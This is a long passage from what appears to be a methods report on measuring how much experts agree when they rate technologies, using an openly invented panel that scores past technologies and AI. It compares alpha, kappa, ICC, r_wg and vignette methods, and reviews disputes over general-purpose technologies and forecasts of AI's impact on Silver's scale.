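Under the ordinal version, a one-point gap counts for more when more of the scores fall on the two values involved. The panel gave the past technologies five 3s, five 4s and three 5s, so a disagreement between 3 and 4 counts as 5 squared, or 25, and one between 4 and 5 counts as 4 squared, or 16.

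Choosing the level of measurement that fits the ratings can raise alpha a lot. When five observers rated 40 newspaper articles for Hayes and Krippendorff, alpha was 0.48 with the ratings treated as nominal and 0.76 with them treated as ordinal, because most disagreements were only one rank apart. The gap is smaller in an example from Krippendorff with four observers and 12 items, where alpha is 0.74 for nominal, 0.82 for ordinal and 0.85 for interval.

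Alpha works with any number of coders and allows for missing scores, which is useful because a historian of steam power, for example, might decline to score AI. The calculation excludes any technology that only one coder has scored, since there is no second score to compare.

The interval version has a simpler form when every coder scores every technology, as Artstein and Poesio show:

interval alpha = 1 − (mean within-technology variance / total variance)

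The mean within-technology variance is the average of the last column in the table of scores. The total variance is the variance of all the scores pooled across technologies. For the five past technologies, these are 0.25 and 1.73, so alpha is 1 − 0.25/1.73, or about 0.86. Adding AI raises the mean within-technology variance to 0.76 and the total variance to 1.87, which lowers alpha to 0.59.

### The intraclass correlation

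The intraclass correlation (ICC) also compares variances. It is typically the variance that reflects real differences between the technologies, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to error. It suits numerical scores. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, set out six forms of it, which depend on who does the scoring and how researchers will use the results. The simplest, ICC(1,1), applies when each technology has its own randomly chosen set of coders:

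ICC(1,1) = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1) × W)

Here k is the number of coders per technology, W is the mean within-technology variance, and B is k times the variance of the technologies' mean scores. Across all six technologies, k is 4, W is 0.764 and B is 5.84, which gives an ICC of 0.62.

In the invented panel, the same four coders score everything, so one of the other forms fits better. ICC(2,1) treats the coders as a sample of the experts who might have done the job. If one coder scores every technology a point higher than the others, ICC(2,1) counts that difference as error. ICC(3,1) is for researchers who care only about these particular coders, and it ignores such constant differences. It measures whether the coders' scores rise and fall together, which Shrout and Fleiss call consistency rather than agreement.

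The choice hardly matters for the invented table, where ICC(2,1) is 0.62 and ICC(3,1) is 0.63. It matters much more in an example from Shrout and Fleiss, also with four judges and six targets, in which the judges used very different parts of the scale. There, ICC(1,1) was 0.17, ICC(2,1) was 0.29 and ICC(3,1) was 0.71. If a paper reports an intraclass correlation of 0.71 without naming the form, readers can't tell whether the judges agreed closely or only ranked things in a similar order.

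The remaining three forms estimate the reliability of the panel's mean score instead of a single coder's. These values are usually higher because averaging cancels out some error. In the invented table, the mean of the four coders has an ICC of 0.87, even with AI included. That would look reassuring in a published paper, although the panel's mean for AI is 3, a score none of the coders gave.

### The coefficients side by side

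The table below shows each statistic for the invented scores. Unweighted and weighted Cohen's kappa use only coders A and B, and the other rows use all four coders.

| Statistic | Data it suits | Five past technologies | With AI added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement (average over pairs) | Any categories, with no correction for chance | 50% | 42% |
| Cohen's kappa (A and B) | Two coders, unordered categories | 0.50 | 0.40 |
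| Weighted kappa, squared distances (A and B) | Two coders, ordered scores | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Fleiss's kappa | Three or more coders, unordered categories | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| AC1 | Unordered categories, including very uneven ones | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Nominal alpha | Any number of coders, unordered categories, gaps allowed | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Ordinal alpha | The same, for ranks | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Interval alpha | The same, for equal steps | 0.86 | 0.59 |
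| ICC(2,1) | Numerical scores, same coders throughout | 0.88 | 0.62 |

Fleiss's kappa, AC1 and nominal alpha are nearly equal because the panel spreads its scores fairly evenly over the scale, so the kappa paradox does not arise. Interval alpha and the ICC would be even closer with more technologies. The largest gap is between the statistics that account for the distance between scores and those that do not.

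For 1-to-5 scores from a panel of experts, ordinal alpha is probably the safest choice. Interval alpha assumes that the step from 1 to 2 on state control is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which would be hard to justify from most codebooks. If the two alphas differ noticeably, the conclusion depends on that assumption, and researchers should report both.

### How the choice of technologies changes alpha

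Alpha can change a great deal without any coder changing a score. The table below calculates interval alpha for different selections from the same invented data:

| Technologies in the set | Mean within-technology variance | Total variance | Interval alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and the Internet | 0.25 | 3.71 | 0.93 |
| Five past technologies | 0.25 | 1.73 | 0.86 |
| Five past technologies and AI | 0.76 | 1.87 | 0.59 |
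| Aviation and electricity | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The coders are exactly as close to one another on aviation and electricity as on nuclear weapons and the Internet. Alpha is low for aviation and electricity because their mean scores are only half a point apart, and a typical difference between coders is enough to hide that gap. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. Coder C gives both technologies a 3, coder D gives both a 4, and only A and B score aviation higher.

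The same coders applied the same rules equally well to every past technology, so the alpha of 0.13 is little evidence of careless coding or a bad codebook. It does mean that these scores cannot establish whether states control aviation more easily than electricity.

A low alpha does not show that the set contains a strange case either. In the invented data, including AI lowers alpha from 0.86 to 0.59 because it triples the mean within-technology variance but barely changes the total variance, since AI's mean score is near the middle of the scale. Alpha could also be 0.59 if coders disagreed moderately about all six technologies, with a variance of 0.76 for each. To tell the two situations apart, a researcher has to look at the spread of scores for AI by itself.

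Range restriction also makes it risky to compare alphas from different studies. The AI specialists in *Future of Work with AI Agents* had alphas of just over 0.5, well below the 0.76 for the newspaper articles. The work tasks may have been harder to rate, or just more alike. A fair comparison needs the same set of technologies, or at least the variances behind each alpha.

### Customary cut-offs

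Content analysts often use two cut-offs that Krippendorff proposed in 1980. Alpha of 0.800 or more counts as good reliability, and values between 0.667 and 0.800 allow only tentative conclusions. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff proposed the lower figure very cautiously and later called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". They also cite a 2002 textbook's conclusion that everyone would accept 0.90, that 0.80 would be acceptable in most situations, and that opinions differ widely about anything lower.

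Medical researchers often use more generous labels from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. A kappa below zero is "poor", from zero up to 0.20 is "slight", up to 0.40 is "fair", up to 0.60 is "moderate", up to 0.80 is "substantial" and above 0.80 is "almost perfect".

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing a single example. In that example, two neurologists sorted patients into four classes, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same class for 64 of 149 patients in Winnipeg, which gives an unweighted kappa of 0.21, or "fair". One more disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.20, or "slight".

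The two conventions can lead to opposite verdicts. A value of 0.65 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but falls below Krippendorff's lower cut-off, so it would not support even tentative conclusions. The invented panel's alpha of 0.59 would be "moderate" by the first standard and unacceptable by the second.

A cut-off also means little without the name of the coefficient. For the scores of the five past technologies, interval alpha is above 0.800, but nominal alpha is 0.40, below even the 0.667 cut-off. Researchers could pass the test by picking whichever version gives the higher value after seeing the data, so they should choose the coefficient beforehand and justify it by the type of scale.

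Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level of agreement "little more than a black art". How much error is tolerable depends on how a forecaster will use the scores and how much harm a mistake would do, so no single value of alpha separates usable scores from useless ones.

### Why few technologies mean wide confidence intervals

A coefficient from a small set of technologies is a rough estimate, because each technology has a large influence on it. For the six invented technologies, interval alpha is 0.59. Leaving out AI raises it to 0.86, leaving out nuclear weapons lowers it to 0.42, and leaving out the Internet lowers it to 0.39. Alpha falls without the Internet because the coders nearly agree about it and because the remaining technologies have more similar scores.

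A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of plausible values. Shrout and Fleiss's formula for ICC(1,1) gives a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.92 for the six invented technologies, so the true reliability could be anywhere from "fair" to "almost perfect" in Landis and Koch's terms. The interval is only approximate because the formula assumes that coders' errors are equally large for every technology, which is plainly untrue of AI here.

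Adding technologies would narrow the interval much more than adding coders. With 40 technologies and the same ICC, the interval would shrink to about 0.48 to 0.75. With six technologies and an unlimited number of coders who disagreed as much as these four, it would still run from roughly 0.39 to 0.91, because six technologies are too few to estimate precisely how much technologies in general vary.

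Researchers may struggle to find enough technologies for these statistics. Artstein and Poesio report a recommendation by Krippendorff that each category should occur often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. If two coders spread their scores evenly over a five-point scale, they would both give a particular score, such as 4, to one technology in 25 by chance, so they would need 125 technologies. By comparison, Vaynman and Volpe's dataset has 29 entries.

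Hayes and Krippendorff recommend bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty in alpha. A computer draws thousands of random samples from the coders' pairs of scores, calculates alpha for each, and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. For the 40 newspaper articles, alpha was 0.76 and the interval ran from 0.71 to 0.81. The same procedure estimates the risk that the true alpha is below a chosen minimum, which is more informative than a pass or fail. That risk was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for 0.80. Because the method resamples pairs of scores rather than whole articles, it may understate how much the result depends on which articles the researchers picked.

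Reporting that agreement is significantly better than chance does not solve the problem. The invented scores pass that test easily, even with AI included, but they are compatible with an ICC as low as 0.24. Hayes and Krippendorff, like Artstein and Poesio, consider the test irrelevant because researchers need to know how far the coders are from perfect agreement.

Confidence intervals can be too narrow when samples are small. In Gwet's simulation of very uneven categories, kappa had a standard deviation of about 0.39 across samples of 20 cases, but the usual formula gave an average estimate of about 0.18. With 100 cases, the formula was nearly right.

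The choice of coders also adds uncertainty. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that the variance formulas then in the literature accounted for the sampling of subjects but not of raters. In the invented panel, interval alpha for all six technologies is 0.87 with only coders A and B, and 0.46 with only A and D. Most of that gap comes from AI, on which A and B differ by one point and A and D by four.

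## Measuring disagreement about a single technology

Alpha and the other coefficients calculated for a whole set of technologies cannot show whether coders score AI less reliably than electricity, because their values depend on which other technologies are in the set. The invented panel's four scores for AI are 1, 2, 4 and 5. Alpha is 0.61 when these are combined with the panel's scores for nuclear weapons and the Internet, but −0.11 when they are combined with its scores for aviation and electricity, even though the coders disagree about AI equally in both cases.

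The alternative is to measure the spread of scores for each technology separately and then compare AI's spread with the others.

### Variance, average deviation and r_wg

The simplest measure is the within-technology variance, which is 0.25 for each past technology in the invented table and 3.33 for AI.

The average deviation is the average distance between the coders' scores and their mean. The coders scored nuclear weapons 5, 5, 4 and 5, for a mean of 4.75, so three scores are 0.25 from the mean and one is 0.75 away. The average deviation is 0.375 for nuclear weapons and every other past technology in the table, and 1.5 for AI. *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* (O'Neill, 2017) reports that Burke and Dunlap suggested a maximum of one sixth of the number of scale points. On a five-point scale the maximum is 0.83, which only AI exceeds.

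AI's average deviation is four times that of the past technologies, but its variance is 13 times as large because squaring gives more weight to large deviations.

Neither measure shows how much spread to expect from coders who know nothing. James, Demaree and Wolf (1983), in *Estimating Within-Group Interrater Reliability With and Without Response Bias*, proposed an index that does, for cases where several judges rate one thing, such as a manuscript submitted to a journal. They called it r_wg, for "within-group":

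r_wg = 1 − (observed variance / variance of random answers)

Random answers here are ones in which every point on the scale is equally likely. With A points, the variance of such answers is (A² − 1)/12, which is 2 on a five-point scale. The index is 1 when all coders give the same score and about 0 when their scores vary as much as random answers would. In an example from James and colleagues, ten judges used all five points of a scale, with a variance of 1.73, so r_wg was 0.13. For the invented scores in the table, r_wg is 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875 for each past technology and 1 − 3.33/2 = −0.67 for AI.

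James and colleagues first described the index as a form of reliability. Ten years later, after criticism, Demaree, Wolf and James (1993), in *rwg*, interpreted it as a measure of agreement about a single target. They had never meant it to replace the intraclass correlation, but they recommended it for sets of scores whose spread differs so much between targets that an intraclass correlation is hard to interpret. The invented panel's scores differ in this way.

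Researchers often treat an r_wg of 0.70 as the minimum for good agreement. O'Neill considers this cutoff unjustified and traces it to a personal communication in 1987, which "amounted to no more than a phone call".

The choice of comparison matters more than the cutoff. Experts who know nothing about a technology may still avoid the ends of the scale, or lean towards high scores because such lists include only famous technologies. James and colleagues therefore calculate the variance of several kinds of biased guessing. If half the guesses are 5, 40% are 4 and 10% are 3, the variance is only 0.44. An observed variance of 0.25 then gives an r_wg of 0.43 instead of 0.875. They advise researchers to use evidence other than the scores to choose a few plausible patterns of guessing, and to report the range of results.

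Another version of the index combines several items, but it assumes that they all measure the same thing, and it rises steeply with the number of items. With an average variance of 1.5, r_wg is 0.25 for one item, 0.40 for two and 0.77 for ten. An analyst who pooled ten attributes of AI could therefore report high agreement even if the coders disagreed widely on each one.

### Negative values and opposed camps

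A negative r_wg means the scores are more spread out than random answers would be on average. This usually happens when coders form groups near opposite ends of the scale, as with AI, which received two low scores and two high ones. James and colleagues recommend replacing negative values with 0. O'Neill objects that this discards information, since 0 suggests guessing while a negative value suggests opposed camps. The replacement also makes agreement look higher on average. According to *Statistical properties of the rWG(J) index of agreement* (2001), this bias is negligible when true agreement is high, but agreement about AI may be low.

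With only four coders, though, a negative value is weak evidence of opposed camps. Four people can answer on a five-point scale in 625 ways. If they answer at random, r_wg is negative 43% of the time, and it is at or below AI's −0.67 about 18% of the time. Random answers also produce an r_wg of 0.875 or more in 37 of the 625 cases (5.9%), so even the close agreement on electricity would narrowly fail a conventional 5% test if it were the only technology scored. For larger panels, a computer can simulate random answers instead of listing them all. *Accurate tests of statistical significance for r(WG) and average deviation interrater agreement* (2003) recommends this approach because the usual chi-square test is inaccurate.

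Researchers who suspect that the coders fall into camps can measure agreement within each camp. O'Neill describes a version of r_wg that averages the variances of the subgroups. Coders A and B gave AI a 1 and a 2, and coders C and D gave it a 4 and a 5, so each pair has a variance of 0.5 and the pooled r_wg is 0.75. But almost any scores appear to agree more once they are sorted into a low group and a high group. The result means much more if the researchers predicted the groups beforehand, for example if they expected specialists in open-source software to give low scores for state control and specialists in chip exports to give high ones.

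### Agreement forced by the ends of the scale

Four whole-number scores on a five-point scale can average 4.75 only if they are 5, 5, 5 and 4. The variance for nuclear weapons therefore had to be 0.25 once the mean was 4.75. The same applies to the Internet, whose mean of 1.25 is possible only with three 1s and a 2. Means near the middle of the scale leave much more room for disagreement:

| Technology | Mean score | Observed variance | Largest variance possible with that mean |
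|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Aviation | 3.75 | 0.25 | 3.58 |
| Electricity | 3.25 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Steam | 2.25 | 0.25 | 3.58 |
| Internet | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| AI | 3.00 | 3.33 | 5.33 |

Comparing AI with nuclear weapons would therefore be misleading, because part of the difference in spread comes from where the means lie. Aviation, electricity and steam are fairer comparisons because their coders could have disagreed widely but did not.

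Brown and Hauenstein proposed an index, a_wg, that adjusts for the mean rating. As O'Neill explains, it equals 1 minus the ratio of twice the observed variance to an estimate of the largest variance possible at that mean. The index is about 0.90 for electricity, 0.89 for both aviation and steam, and −0.25 for AI. With four coders and a five-point scale, it is valid only for means between 2 and 4, so it can't be used for nuclear weapons or the Internet.

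The ends of the scale can also hide disagreement about AI. Suppose one coder expects people to use AI as widely as electricity and another expects them to use it far more widely. If the codebook gives electricity a 5, the highest score, both coders must give AI a 5, and the variance of their scores is zero. Researchers could avoid this by leaving room on the scale above the highest-scoring past technology.

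### Anchoring vignettes

Two coders can hold the same view of a technology and still give it different scores because one is stricter. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, developed anchoring vignettes to correct for this. A vignette is a short description of an imaginary case, which respondents score on the same scale as the real case. Since everyone reads the same description, differences in their scores indicate differences in how they use the scale.

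King and colleagues tested the method by asking 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in government. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican ones, although Mexican voters had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election. The respondents also rated the influence of five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water. The one with the least influence could not vote, thought that no one in the government cared, and suffered in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that person's. After the correction, the Mexican respondents scored higher than the Chinese ones.

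Researchers could apply the method to state control of technology in three steps. They would first write several vignettes, such as these:

- **Low control:** anyone can build the device at home from common parts, using instructions that are freely available.
- **Medium control:** only large factories can make the device, but dozens of countries have such factories.
- **High control:** the device needs a rare material that only three government plants produce.

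Each coder would then score the vignettes along with the real technologies. Finally, the researchers would replace each coder's score for AI with its position relative to that coder's vignette scores: 1 if it is below the low vignette, 2 if equal to it, 3 if between the low and medium vignettes, and so on up to 7 if above the high one.

Suppose a strict coder scores the three vignettes 1, 2 and 4 and gives AI a 2, while a lenient coder scores them 3, 4 and 5 and gives AI a 4. Both coders rate AI the same as the medium vignette, so both adjusted scores are 4 and the disagreement disappears. If both coders had scored the vignettes 1, 3 and 5, their adjusted scores for AI would be 3 and 5, and the disagreement would remain.

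The method assumes that each coder applies the same standards to the vignettes as to the real technology, and that all coders understand the vignettes and the question in the same way. The first assumption would fail if a coder who finds AI alarming demanded stronger evidence of control for AI than for an imaginary device. Vignettes also cannot correct for differences in how coders understand the question, such as when one takes "AI" to mean software and another takes it to include data centres.

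When a panel scores many technologies, an analyst can partly judge how strict each coder is. Coder B scored four of the five past technologies a point higher than coder C, so B is the more lenient of the two, yet B gave AI a 2 and C gave it a 4. Differences in strictness therefore hide part of their disagreement about AI. An analyst can make a rough correction by subtracting each coder's average score for the past technologies from all of that coder's scores. The variance for AI then rises from 3.33 to 3.72, while the average variance for the past technologies falls from 0.25 to 0.13. Vignettes would still help because they give every coder the same facts, whereas coders may know different facts about a real technology.

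### The V-Dem measurement model

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) has to make scores from thousands of experts comparable. Typically, about five experts independently rate each country in each year on a set of questions. One question asks how free citizens are from political killings, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (fully). *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) explains how the project combines these ratings.

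The model assumes that each country has a true value on a continuous scale, which the experts cannot observe directly. Each expert perceives this value with some random error, and the typical size of the error differs between experts. The expert then turns the perception into a score using personal thresholds, so one expert may say "mostly respected" where another says "somewhat respected". The probability that an expert gives a particular score is:

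F((upper threshold − true value) / error size) − F((lower threshold − true value) / error size)

F is a cumulative distribution function, usually that of the normal distribution. Suppose that AI's true value for state control is 0.4 and that two coders have the same error size, 0.5. The first coder gives a 4 to any technology they perceive as between 0.3 and 1.2, so the probability that they give AI a 4 is about 52%. The second coder is stricter and gives a 4 only between 0.6 and 1.2, so the probability is 29%.

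The model estimates the true values, thresholds and error sizes together. An expert whose ratings usually fit with the others' gets a smaller estimated error and more weight. The model also assumes that experts who rate the same country have similar thresholds, which helps when there are few ratings.

Thresholds are hard to compare between experts who rate different countries. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate additional countries and has included vignettes in every survey round since 2016. It replaced about 20% of the worst-performing vignettes in its 2018 update.

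A technology panel would need the same kind of overlap. If historians scored only steam and engineers scored only AI, no model could separate differences between the technologies from differences in how the two professions score. V-Dem found a similar difference in scoring when experts on the period before 1900 and experts on later periods both rated the years 1900 to 1920. Many of the historical experts gave higher scores, probably because they were comparing those years with a less democratic past.

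The model is less useful for finding out whether AI is unusually hard to score, because it estimates a separate error size for each expert but not for each case. It also assumes that experts are right on average and that each expert uses the same thresholds for every case, although Pemstein and colleagues are considering ways to relax the second assumption. If a panel split into two camps over AI, the model would probably place AI somewhere between them and treat the split as random error.

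### Comparing one AI with many past technologies

A panel can include dozens of past technologies but only one AI, and some technology must have the largest spread in scores. If AI were no different from the others in this respect, each technology would be equally likely to have the largest spread, so with N past technologies the probability for AI would be 1/(N + 1).

This gives a simple rank test. With the five past technologies in the invented table, AI would rank first by chance one time in six (17%). If the analyst keeps only aviation, electricity and steam because of the scale-end problem, the probability rises to 25%. It falls to the conventional 5% threshold only with at least 19 past technologies. A tie for first place does not count as AI ranking first, and ties are common in small panels because four whole-number scores can produce only a limited number of different variances.

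Adding coders does not lower this probability. Asking them to score AI again every year does not lower it either, because each year's scores depend on the previous year's. V-Dem avoids a similar mistake by treating a run of years in which no expert changes a rating as a single observation. If each year counted separately, decades of unchanged scores would make the experts look far more reliable than the evidence justifies.

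Testing many attributes separately also makes false positives more likely. With 19 past technologies and ten unrelated attributes, AI would have the largest spread on at least one attribute about 40% of the time by chance. Researchers should run a single test, either on one attribute chosen in advance or on each technology's average spread across all the attributes.

The rank test uses only the order of the technologies by variance, so it gives the same result whether AI's variance is slightly larger than the next largest or 13 times as large.

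### Excess disagreement as a ratio

A multilevel model can estimate how much more experts' scores vary for AI than for past technologies. The usual intraclass correlation assumes that errors have the same variance for every case. Williams, Martin and Rast (2021), in *Putting the individual into reliability*, instead estimate a separate variance for each case. They applied their model to an experiment in which 121 people each completed about 90 trials of a reaction-time task. The least consistent person's variance was about 11 times that of the most consistent person. The usual intraclass correlation was 0.21, but individual values ranged from 0.08 to 0.51.

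For a panel of coders, each technology would take the place of a person in the experiment. The model has two parts:

score = overall mean + technology effect + coder effect + error

log(error variance for a technology) = average for past technologies + that technology's deviation

The coder effect, which Williams and colleagues did not need, allows for strict and lenient coders. The logarithm ensures that every variance is positive.

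Excess disagreement is then AI's error variance divided by that of a typical past technology, when the same coders score both under the same rules. A ratio of 1 means no excess. In the invented table, ignoring coder effects, the ratio is 3.33/0.25, or about 13.

Four coders are too few to estimate this ratio precisely. A standard formula for comparing two variances, applied to AI and the three past technologies near the middle of the scale, gives a 95% interval from about 2.6 to 190. The upper end is impossible because AI's variance cannot exceed 5.33 on a five-point scale, which would make the ratio 21. The formula assumes normally distributed errors, which four whole-number scores cannot have. But the lower end is above 1, which still suggests that AI's higher variance is not due to chance. With 30 coders and the same variances, the interval would narrow to roughly 8 to 26.

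Smaller differences are much harder to detect. Martinková, Bartoš and Brabec (2022), in *Assessing inter-rater reliability with heterogeneous variance components models*, simulated two groups of cases, each rated three times, in which one group's error variance was 1.5 times the other's. Their method correctly favoured a difference in variance only 40% of the time with 25 cases per group, and 97% of the time with 200. An AI panel would have only one case in one of the groups, so it would need many coders to detect an excess this small.

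A ratio well above 1 shows that coders disagree more about AI than about a typical past technology. Whether that is unusual depends on how much coder disagreement varies among past technologies. If 95% of them have variances within a factor of 7 of the typical value, a ratio of 13 would put AI outside the usual range. If that factor were 19, the same ratio would fall within the range. Adding coders would make the estimate of each variance more precise, but estimating how widely the variances normally differ requires more technologies.

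## How much experts disagree about past technologies and about AI

Experts still disagree about technologies that people have used for more than a century, so some disagreement about AI would be normal. The amounts of disagreement are hard to compare. Most of the evidence on past technologies comes from economists' arguments over which ones count as general-purpose and from attempts to rank inventions by impact, whereas the evidence on AI comes mainly from surveys that ask large panels for forecasts.

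### Which technologies are general-purpose

Economists have written about general-purpose technologies since the 1990s, when Bresnahan and Trajtenberg asked whether these technologies were "engines of growth", but economists have never agreed on which technologies qualify. *General purpose technologies in theory, application and controversy* (Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, 2017) quotes a 2012 paper by Cantner and Vannuccini that describes a "knife-edge distinction" between two groups of scholars. One group recognises only two or three such technologies since the Industrial Revolution: the steam engine, electrification and, with more doubt, information and communication technology (ICT). The other accepts many more.

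Bekar and colleagues belong to the second group. They call a technology general-purpose if it has six characteristics:

- It develops together with the technologies that support it, as computers help engineers design the chips for better computers.
- It makes many later inventions possible, as electricity did for the computer.
- Some of those later inventions change economic, political or social life, as social media have changed politics.
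- It has no close substitutes in most of its uses.
- People use it across much or all of the economy.
- It starts out crude and grows more complex.

This list is much like a codebook with six attributes, and the authors apply it point by point to electricity and to the three-masted sailing ship. They find all six attributes in both, although some of their readers had denied that the ship qualifies. The ship is weakest on range of uses. It carried freight, passengers and messages and served as a warship, but electricity has far more uses. The authors accept the ship because large parts of the European economy came to depend on sea transport.

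They also offer two definitions that differ in one phrase. Under the stricter one, a general-purpose technology "has many uses" across most of the economy. Under the looser one, which they prefer, it only has to be "widely used", so a technology with a single broad use, such as transport, can qualify. The table below applies the narrow list and both definitions to seven technologies. Its entries for lasers under the two definitions follow from the authors' remark that people use lasers in everything from astronomy to shops and hospitals.

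| Technology | Narrow list | "Has many uses" | "Widely used" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electricity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ICT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lasers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Railways | No | No | Yes |
| Motor vehicles | No | No | Yes |
| Aircraft | No | No | Yes |

On average, two columns match for 62% of the technologies, and nominal alpha for the whole table is 0.18. If the narrow list leaves out ICT, as some of its supporters might, alpha falls to 0.04. These values measure agreement between definitions, not between independent coders, and two of the three definitions come from the same authors. The values also depend on which technologies the table includes. Adding ten minor inventions that every column rejects, such as the felt-tipped pen, would raise alpha from 0.18 to 0.61. Still, people who know the same history of the railways can classify them differently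 if they use different definitions.

Some economists define general-purpose technologies by their effects. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), for example, require a technology to have a "protracted aggregate impact" on the economy. Bekar and colleagues object that this rules out lasers, which meet all six of their own conditions but fitted into the existing economy without much disruption. They also think economists should be free to ask whether general-purpose technologies raise growth, which they couldn't do if the definition already assumed the answer.

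The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. In a 2011 book, Field asks whether the histories of steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to justify grouping them together. He also points out that a single-purpose invention like the cotton gin can greatly affect productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes but hardly any effect. Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen fails their test because it has close substitutes. They concede that technologies vary continuously from very specific to very general, so any cut-off will leave borderline cases.

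### Is electricity an exception?

Electricity is on almost every list of general-purpose technologies, but the economists Moser and Nicholas (2004) wrote that their patent data contradict the hypothesis that it was one. Compared with patents in other fields, such as chemicals, electricity patents received fewer citations from later patents, and those citations came from a narrower range of industries and over a shorter time.

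Bekar and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this conclusion:

- The inventor of a washing machine or a radio depends on electricity but has no legal reason to cite a patent on it.
- Many important changes, such as rearranging a factory around machines with their own motors, never led to a patent.
- Some of the patents that Moser and Nicholas counted as chemical were for parts of electrical systems, such as an alloy for electric contacts.
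- The study left out computers and communications, two of the largest uses of electricity, because the data were missing.

These objections are convincing about breadth of use. Hardly any factory or household in a rich country could operate without electricity between 1976 and 2002, the period the citations cover. But the dispute shows that two careful teams can give a familiar technology opposite scores when one looks at patents and the other at how people use it.

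Bekar and colleagues argue that researchers can prove that a technology is general-purpose but can rarely prove that it isn't, since further research might find the missing characteristics. This makes disagreement harder to resolve, because a coder who followed this rule would have to choose between "yes" and "not yet shown". Moser and Nicholas, by contrast, treat a lack of evidence in the patents as grounds for a "no".

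Experts also disagree about when a technology was general-purpose. For a comparison with information technology, Jovanovic and Rousseau date the era of electricity from 1894 to 1930. Bekar and colleagues think electricity's time as a general-purpose technology is far from over, because many inventions since 1930 would have been impossible without it. A coder asked whether electricity was general-purpose in 1960 could therefore cite published work for either answer. Bekar and colleagues also say that computers clearly were not general-purpose in 1950 and clearly were by 1990, but that the date of the change is open to argument.

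AI does not look unusually controversial on this attribute. *AI and the Economy* (2026) gives the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the Internet as examples of general-purpose technologies, and finds that AI meets all three of its conditions for being one. *Engines of Power* (2021) reached the same verdict using much the same conditions. However, neither test covers close substitutes. A coder using the longer list would have to decide whether human workers and ordinary software are close substitutes for AI, and experts might well disagree about that.

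### Ranking past technologies by impact

Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, from the book *On the Edge* (2024), gives technologies a score instead of a yes or no. Like the earthquake scale it is named after, it is logarithmic, so each level stands for roughly ten times the impact of the one below. Higher levels are also rarer. The upper levels are:

| Level | Meaning | Silver's examples |
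|---|---|---|
| 5 | Important within its category | A leading brand of windscreen wipers |
| 6 | A candidate for technology of the year | Post-it notes (6.0), the video recorder (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | A leading technology of the decade | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the Internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
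| 10 | Starts a new epoch for the planet | AI taking over humanity's dominant position |

Silver calls nuclear weapons an odd case and ranks them by their expected impact. Their effect on daily life is not obvious to people in a country with its own arsenal, but they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity. A coder who counted only what nuclear weapons have done so far might rank them lower. So even the score of a technology from the 1940s can depend partly on events that have not happened.

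The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, accepts most of Silver's placements but disputes a few. Silver puts the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s, while Mowshowitz gives it a low 6 at best. Mowshowitz also thinks credit cards, which Silver rates a low 7, could plausibly be an 8. Each difference is about one level, which would mean a factor of ten in impact if readers took the scale literally.

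Mowshowitz also ran polls in which readers chose the more important of two or more technologies. The blockchain lost heavily to several of Silver's 6s, and the microwave oven, another 6, lost to the 7s. Both results support Mowshowitz's scores. Electricity easily beat cars and the Internet, although Silver puts all three at level 8. These polls show which technology most people rank higher, but not how far apart they would place the technologies or how much their individual scores would vary.

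Two people's scores are weak evidence about experts in general, and these two sets were not independent. Mowshowitz read Silver's scores first, which probably made the two agree more. He then wrote mostly about the scores that seemed wrong to him, which makes their disagreement look larger. Mowshowitz does not dispute Silver's 8 for electricity. They disagree most about the blockchain, perhaps because it is a recent technology whose uses are still developing.

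### What the panel expects of AI by 2040

In the summer of 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* used Silver's scale to ask its members what net impact AI will have had on society by the end of 2040. Each member divided 100% of probability among levels 5 to 10. An expert torn between a 7 and a 9 could put half on each, whereas a single score of 8 would not have shown this uncertainty. Researchers can later check the answers to most of the panel's questions, but not this one, which the organisers consider "inherently subjective". They offered ten prizes of $200 for the most thoughtful explanations across the survey.

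The organisers asked again between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The table gives the average probabilities, some of them obtained by subtraction.

| Level | Experts, 2025 | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2026 | Public, 2025 |
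|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | 37% | 30% | 34.5% | 57% |
| 8 | 31% | 35% | 34% | 21% |
| 9 or 10 | 32% | 35% | 31.5% | 22% |

In 2026 the experts gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, for a total of 35% for the top two levels. The average expert therefore thought AI was as likely to match or surpass the printing press as it was to match electricity.

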